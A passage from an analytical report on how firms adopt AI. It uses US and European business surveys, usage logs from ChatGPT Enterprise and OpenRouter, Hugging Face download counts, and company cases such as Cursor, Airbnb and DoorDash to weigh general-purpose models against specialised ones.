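A firm that uses AI only for marketing may have bought a special-purpose marketing tool, or it may have an ordinary chatbot subscription that its other departments don't use. The 57% figure is therefore evidence of limited use, but it doesn't show whether the systems are specialised. It does reduce the likelihood that the typical firm runs dozens of different AI systems, at least ones that its managers know about.

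Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported that workers used it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two-thirds of firms limited it to three or fewer tasks. A single chatbot can do the three most common tasks, so even firms that use generative AI for more tasks may not have more systems.

### Growth during 2026

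The share of firms using AI in the Census survey grew slowly in the first half of 2026. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, when it was 19.8%. The growth came from firms with at least 20 employees, while the share among smaller firms did not change significantly. TechInformed, describing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter.

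By August, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* (Poleg, 2026). The dashboard uses only answers to the new question.

By the Census Bureau's measure, nearly four-fifths of American firms, most of them very small, did not report using any AI in mid-2026. This limits how much anyone can infer from current use, because firms that have yet to adopt AI may choose different systems from those that adopted it early.

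### Differences between sectors

The ranking of American sectors by AI use has changed since 2017. The next table compares the Annual Business Survey with the Census Bureau's newer survey. The levels of use are not comparable, because the older survey's AI question covered only production and the newer one covers any business function, but the order of the sectors is still informative.

| Sector | AI used in production, 2017 | AI used in any function, 2025–26 |
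|---|---|---|
| Information | About 12% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | Under 6%, including real estate | 33.9% |
| Retail | About 4% | About 14% |
| Manufacturing | About 12% | About 12% |

Manufacturing was one of the two leading sectors in AI use in 2017. It now ranks in the lower half, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Finance has moved up. Language models are an obvious reason, since they are more useful to a bank that handles documents than to a factory that makes car parts. The 2018 survey's list of technologies may also have favoured manufacturers, because it included guided vehicles and machine vision.

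The effect of the Census Bureau's new wording also varied widely by sector. Based on Allen's figures, reported use rose from about 4.7% to 12.2% in manufacturing, an increase of 159%, and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, such as law and engineering, an increase of 47%. The old question already covered much of the use in professional services, because a lawyer who drafts a contract with AI is using it to produce the firm's service. Many manufacturers apparently use AI in the office but not on the production line.

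Averages for whole sectors hide large differences. In 2017, over 23% of medical and diagnostic laboratories used AI, about four times the national average. At the end of 2025, use among very large firms in information, professional services and finance reached 50% to 60%. (Bonney and colleagues put the numbers 51, 54 and 52 beside these sectors on a poster about the study, but those are industry codes, not percentages.)

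European figures show a similar gap between office work and physical work. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees, excluding those in finance. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) gives the shares of firms using AI in 2021, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives those for 2025.

| Sector | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
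| Information and communication | 25% | Over 60% |
| Professional and scientific services | 17% | 40% |
| Electricity and other utilities | 9% | 34% |
| Construction | 5% | Generally below 12% |
| All sectors surveyed | 8% | 20% |

Nearly all of this growth happened after 2023. The overall share was 7.7% in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023, so the 2021 column is a reasonable guide to most sectors' rates in 2023. The rate for utilities almost quadrupled, which makes them an exception to the idea that AI has spread mainly through office industries. But power companies also employ lawyers, marketers and customer-service staff, and these figures don't show whether they use AI to run the grid or to answer emails.

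Firms in the leading sectors tend to use several types of AI together, while those in sectors such as construction typically use only one. What firms used AI for in 2021 also depended strongly on their sector. 40% of manufacturers that used AI used it in production, while 40% of retailers that used AI used it for marketing or sales. These different uses are necessary for a varied market, but they don't prove that the firms' systems were different.

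### Which technologies grew in Europe

Eurostat asks about each kind of AI separately, so its data can show whether growth came only from language and content generation. In 2021, no technology was clearly ahead. Among large firms, 15% used AI to automate workflows or help with decisions and 13% used machine learning to analyse data, but only 5% used AI to generate language, the lowest share of any technology. By 2025, the most common uses among all firms were analysing written text (12%), generating images, video or audio (10%) and generating written or spoken language (9%), according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

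The table below combines these figures with Eurostat data reported by Euronews (2025) for speech recognition and by TechRound for the last three rows.

| Technology | Earlier share of firms | Later share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing written text | 2% (2021) | 12% (2025) |
| Generating written or spoken language | 1% (2021) | 9% (2025) |
| Recognising speech | 2% (2021) | 4.8% (2024) |
| Analysing data with machine learning | 2% (2021) | 2.6% (2023) |
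| Recognising images | 2% (2021) | 2.2% (2023) |
| Robots and autonomous vehicles | 1% (2021) | 0.9% (2023) |

The use of language technologies clearly grew a great deal. The use of image recognition, robots and machine learning for data analysis barely changed between 2021 and 2023, but AI use as a whole barely changed then either. The table's latest figures for these three are from 2023, before the rapid growth began, so it can't show whether they took part in that growth. None of the three was among the most common uses in 2025, which means that each had a share of about 9% or less. Machine learning's share could have more than tripled since 2023 and still be below that.

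Between 2024 and 2025, the share of firms using any AI rose by 6.5 percentage points. The share using AI to analyse text rose by 4.9 points and the share using it to generate language rose by 3.4 points, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. These two increases add up to more than 6.5 points, so some firms must have started using both technologies or added one of them to the AI they already used.

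Part of the overall rise may come from a change in the survey. Eurostat first asked about generating images, video and audio in 2025, according to Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025). A firm that had used AI since 2023, but only to make pictures, would have counted as a new user in 2025.

The European evidence therefore suggests that language and content generation were the main source of growth, though use of other technologies may also have grown. The British results suggest that it did, at least during 2025. This growth matters to the case for special-purpose AI because recognising images and controlling vehicles are more likely than writing text to need a system built for the job. For robots, the number of machines sold is better evidence than a survey in which a firm with one robot gives the same answer as a firm with a thousand.

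### AI inside purchased software

A small shop may use several AI systems without knowing it. The company that processes its card payments screens them for fraud, an advertising platform decides who sees its ads, and its email provider filters out spam. The owner may therefore answer no when the Census Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks.

Buying software makes this kind of mistake more likely. In 2021, 53% of European firms that used AI had bought ready-to-use commercial products, while 55% of AI users in the information and communication sector had developed their own. A firm that trains a model knows it has one, but a firm that buys accounting software may not realise that the software uses AI to sort its invoices. The 53% covers only firms that recognised what they had bought as AI, so the true share of AI users who buy ready-made products is probably higher.

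Surveys probably miss more special-purpose AI than general-purpose AI, because people who type questions into a chatbot know they are using AI, while a shop's fraud filter works without anyone there noticing. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how far general models have overtaken older, narrower systems. They can also overcount AI, since vendors like to describe ordinary software as AI and some customers will believe them.

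Correcting the undercount would raise the adoption rate of special-purpose AI much more than the number of different systems. If 100,000 shops use the same payments company, they all depend on the same few fraud models, so counting them would add 100,000 firms that use AI but very few new systems.

### Chatbots that count as narrow technology

Surveys can also make general-purpose models look like special-purpose ones. Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) defines the seven technologies in Eurostat's earlier questions by what they do. Text mining, for example, is any technology that analyses written text. Before chatbots, that usually meant software made for the purpose, such as a program that sorted customer complaints by subject. Now a manager can paste a contract into a chatbot, ask when it expires, and correctly report that the firm uses text mining.

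The Census results suggest that this is common, since 47% of the firms whose workers use generative AI reported using it to analyse documents. This could also help explain why text analysis grew so quickly in Europe in the same years as language generation. Some European firms may have bought specialised text-mining software, but many probably used the same chatbot for both tasks.

A single subscription could account for several of the technologies a firm reports in a survey, because many chatbots can transcribe speech, describe photographs, analyse spreadsheets and draw pictures as well as write text. A firm that reported four technologies might have four specialised products or one general one, so the average of two technologies per firm in the four-country survey is not evidence of two systems per firm.

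It is also possible to mistake a special-purpose system for a general-purpose one. If an online shop fine-tunes a small language model only to write product descriptions, its managers would tick "text generation using large language models", as would managers at a firm that gives all its staff ChatGPT. The categories for robots and autonomous vehicles are more reliable, because nobody would count a chatbot subscription as either, but few firms use these technologies.

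A better survey would ask firms to name each AI product they use, the tasks they use it for, and whether anyone has adapted the underlying model. Many firms couldn't answer the last question, so records of the models organisations run are a useful addition to managers' reports.

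## Records of which models organisations run

Records of what people do with AI can help answer questions that surveys leave open. The main public records are ChatGPT logs, logs from a marketplace where developers pay for access to many models, and download counts for open models, whose parameters anyone can copy and adapt. Each covers a different group of users, and none covers everything a company runs.

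### One chatbot for many kinds of work

OpenAI sells companies ChatGPT Enterprise, a centrally managed version of its chatbot. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the product's records up to March 2026. They examined what people used it for in 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, taken six months after each adopted the product. The customers tend to be large. Among American public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. The data exclude personal accounts, cheaper subscriptions and requests that a company's own software sends to OpenAI's models.

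An automated classifier sorted the messages into 60 kinds of task, according to TechInformed. In a given week, more than half of active users used the chatbot for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Large shares also used it for research, planning, data analysis, legal questions or tax. Finance staff asked more about tax and engineers more about bugs, but the same few tasks accounted for most of the messages in every industry.

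So one general-purpose product covers a wide range of office work, which a survey could only suggest. Output from ChatGPT Enterprise grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. But the records don't cover the other systems those firms run. An insurer whose staff draft letters in ChatGPT may still price its policies with dozens of its own models, and a message about tax doesn't mean the chatbot replaced any tax software. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, which paid the other two as contractors.

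### Requests through a marketplace

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A developer who has settled on one model has less reason to use such a service, so its customers probably use a wider variety of models than most developers. Companies that buy directly from a laboratory or run models on their own servers don't appear in the data.

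Closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service, handled most of the tokens, but open models' share reached about a third by late 2025. Use of open models also became more varied. Two DeepSeek models had over half of open-model traffic in late 2024. A year later, no model had more than a quarter, and five to seven had substantial shares. Most of these are competing general-purpose models, so the added variety mostly reflects more suppliers rather than more kinds of AI.

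Small open models, with fewer than 15 billion parameters, lost share to larger ones on OpenRouter. Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia recommended the opposite shift, towards small models, for agents. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that people often run small models on their own hardware, so total use of small models may have grown despite this fall in share.

More than half of open-model tokens went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Like buyers of AI companions, many of these users want the system to seem humanlike. But roleplay may be much less common among businesses, and the classification is based on only about 0.25% of requests.

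*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who makes and uses open models, considered OpenRouter's data but used filtered download counts instead. It argues that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures favour models that are hard to buy elsewhere.

### Downloads of open models

Hugging Face had 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). A repository is a folder of files for one model, and its record usually includes a task label, such as image classification or text generation, and a download count (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). The total is a poor count of different AI systems because many repositories hold repackaged copies of the same model or abandoned experiments.

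*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the most downloaded text-generating models in a 30-day snapshot tended to be small. On OpenRouter, however, small models were losing share. Both can be true, because people who run small models at home have to download them but don't need a marketplace. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, automated software tests also inflate small models' download counts by repeatedly downloading the same ones. A company that downloads a large model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one download.

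*The ATOM Report* nevertheless found that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available. Consistent with this, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository over a recent year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), and for about 49% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. Downloads may therefore be a reasonable guide to which developers' models people use, but they are less reliable for comparing small models with large ones.

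### Why the measures rank models differently

Suppose a company uses three models in a month. A small classifier on its own server sorts incoming emails, DeepSeek-V4-Pro summarises documents, and Anthropic's Fable handles a few difficult questions. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) put the price of a million output tokens at about $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 for Fable. The example's other numbers are invented, and it ignores the cost of input.

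| Model | Downloads | Requests | Output tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 300, mostly by automated tests | 1,000,000 | 10 million | $5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 50,000 | 50 million | $43.50 |
| Fable | 0 | 2,000 | 4 million | $200 |

The classifier has the most downloads and requests, DeepSeek processes the most tokens, and Fable accounts for 80% of spending but only 0.2% of requests. Someone who measured spending would conclude that this company relies on a leading general model, while someone who measured requests would conclude that it relies on a special-purpose model.

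Real data show similar differences between counts of tokens and counts of requests or messages. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over half by November. But programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones, so half the tokens would be only 20% to 25% of the requests. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that its business customers sent 8 times as many ChatGPT messages as a year earlier, while their own software used 320 times as many reasoning tokens per organisation.

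### Three companies in a congressional report

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They consider the practice a security risk and chose Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common the practice is. But the investigators obtained documents and briefings from all three companies, which have also publicly described some of their choices.

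Anysphere, the parent company of Cursor, built its coding model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It said so only after releasing Composer 2, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base as Kimi K2.5, a general model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor's researchers chose it for its knowledge of programming, how well it predicted the company's own code and kept track of changing information, and how efficiently it would run. They trained it further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions.

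| Model | Score on Cursor's own test | Score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 |

The extra training raised Kimi's score on Cursor's test by 25 points. The gain on the public test was under 9 points, and it almost disappears if the baseline is the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi with its own software. Cursor's test comes from its engineers' sessions, which closely resemble the training tasks. It is therefore a biased test of programming in general, but a sensible one for a company whose customers work in Cursor. The researchers also found that Composer 2, which isn't a small model, cost about as much per task as smaller models, or as large ones set to think less.

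Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). At that rate, the summariser would pass the higher break-even volume in the home-care example, 7.2 million uses, in 29 days. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026)), and called it "fast and cheap".

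Airbnb also adapts models from elsewhere. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notes for the company's support staff during a conversation. It combines a fine-tuned version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, with a small classifier that removes trivial notes. The system cut the time staff spent on each case by 3% compared with summarising everything at once. Airbnb therefore has at least three adapted models for customer support alone.

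### How DoorDash divides work between models

DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. This count may overstate the variety because the threshold is low, and $125,000 in total would be enough for all 25 families to meet it. The company could replace most of them almost immediately, although one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, so their use of these models wouldn't appear in the developers' sales figures.

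Andy Fang, a founder of DoorDash, has said that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi. In an engineering post, DoorDash says it tested dividing work between models in its code-review system. One model, the scout, looks for suspicious passages, and another, the reviewer, investigates the most promising leads and discards false alarms. The company ran different pairs of models on 105 past code changes and measured the share of known problems each pair found, giving more weight to serious ones.

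| Scout | Reviewer | Weighted share of problems found | Cost per code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 65.2% | $3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in production) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.6% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% | $2.35 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 30.7% | $0.75 |

Replacing Sonnet with Kimi as the scout cut the cost by 40%, but the system found fewer problems. Pairing Kimi with the stronger reviewer gave the best result. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab announced that Kimi and Fable had beaten the models it relied on before and cost less, but in this test the saving over the production system was only 10 cents, or under 3%.

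The test supports using several models for one job, but all the models in the table are general-purpose. Their instructions and place in the process make them specialised. DoorDash designed and graded the test itself, partly with AI. The production system in the test used only Claude models, so the company's post doesn't confirm that Kimi was reviewing code in daily use.

### Replacing a general model for one job

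Other companies have moved a single task from a general model to an adapted one. Thomson Reuters replaced Claude with Thomson-1, a model it developed from Qwen, for reviewing documents. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, argued that specialising an open model can give good results at lower cost (Fortune (2026)).

Intercom tested a replacement for GPT-4.1 in Fin, its customer-service agent, at the step that identifies a customer's problem. It fine-tuned several open models on 60,000 examples. A version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters gave an answer rate of 63.4%, against 63.3% for GPT-4.1. The smallest model, with 8 billion, reached only 55%, which wasn't good enough. Intercom also compared the meaning of the models' outputs with that of GPT-4.1's, but this measures imitation and can't reveal errors that both share. It planned to make the final decision by comparing how many real customers'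 problems each version resolved (Fin).

Good results in tests don't always carry over to real use. Shopify fine-tuned Qwen to turn merchants' requests into automated workflows, such as tagging large orders. The fine-tuned model was 2.2 times as fast as the leading general model it replaced and 68% cheaper, according to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-32B for Automated Workflow Generation from Natural Language* (2026). But at first there was a 35% gap in the rate at which merchants activated the workflows. Shopify closed it by retraining the model every week on data from real merchants, which added a cost that a simple price comparison would not include.

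All these companies moved from a general model to an adapted one. This is weak evidence of the overall trend, because a company that has cut its bill has more reason to publicise the change than one that has given up on a custom model. GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT, which suggests that firms might also move from custom models to general ones.

Many firms also save money by switching to a cheaper general model without adapting it. Coinbase halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. At Uber, a code review costs at most $0.30 with an open model and $0.50 to $2.50 with a leading closed model, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Counting every switch to an open model as a move to special-purpose AI would therefore overstate how far special-purpose AI has spread.

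### What the leading laboratories sell

The laboratories that make general models also offer some specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code are for programming. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* presents a model with only 270 million parameters, which customers can download for free and fine-tune into their own specialised models for jobs such as classifying text or extracting data.

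A laboratory's next general model can outperform its specialised one. GPT-5.4, a general model, scored about 5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, on Cursor's test. But GPT-5.3 Codex scored higher on Terminal-Bench, another programming test, with 77.3 against 75.1 for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.4 is newer, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of specialising from a few months of general progress.

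The laboratories' models differ more in size and price than in the tasks they are built for. Kotlin (2026), a programming language project, tested models on programming tasks in November 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of the tasks at $0.84 each, and its cheaper Sonnet 5.5 solved 68.0% at $0.22 each. Both are general models, so a company that uses one for hard problems and the other for easy ones has two systems, but neither is built for a particular job.

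Some products choose between models automatically. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. Junie, a coding agent in Kotlin's test, combined Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's GPT 6 Luna and solved 69.7% of tasks at $0.35 each, less than half the cost of Opus alone. Developers on OpenRouter can also name one model as a fallback for another (*Demand for LLMs* (2025)). Routing can send easy requests to a small model, which gives customers much of the saving they would get from a fine-tuned specialist without building anything. This may reduce the demand for such specialists.

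### Shared ancestors and missing systems

The adapted models in these accounts do different jobs, but most come from the same few families.

| Adapted model | Job | Base family |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's assistant and summariser | Customer support | Qwen |
| Fin's test model | Identifying customers' problems | Qwen |
| Shopify's model | Building workflows | Qwen |
| Thomson-1 | Reviewing documents | Qwen |
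| Composer 2 | Programming | Kimi |
| Harvey Tenet | Legal work | Kimi |
| Airbnb's note-taker | Customer support | Mixtral |

The seven entries trace back to three model families, an example of many products descending from a few models. The list isn't a fair sample, though, because journalists and politicians have been particularly interested in Chinese models. A family can also include several models with separate parameters. Fin's model has 14 billion parameters and Shopify's has 32 billion, so they don't necessarily share every flaw.

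Some models have several generations of ancestors. SemiAnalysis explains that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion more tokens. Cursor then turned K2.5 into Composer 2. The part of Kimi that handles text follows a design from DeepSeek, but sharing a design doesn't pass on the other model's parameters or what it learned.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in download data. Developers have published 85,000 variations of Google's Gemma models (Google's *Own your AI*), equal to about 3% of all repositories on Hugging Face. To account for this, some analyses in *Economies of Open Intelligence* credit downloads of an adapted model to the model it came from, but this works only when the developer discloses the base model. A company can adapt an open model privately and sell it under a new name, so nobody can yet say what share of commercial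 models descends from the few most popular ones. The House chairs proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

The records also leave out nearly all special-purpose AI that doesn't use language models. Ant International's fraud model and Meta's hundreds of advertising models run inside the companies that built them, so they don't appear in OpenRouter's or ChatGPT's logs, and their owners have no reason to publish them on Hugging Face. If a bank had 40 in-house models for fraud and credit risk and one ChatGPT Enterprise subscription, only the subscription would appear in these data.
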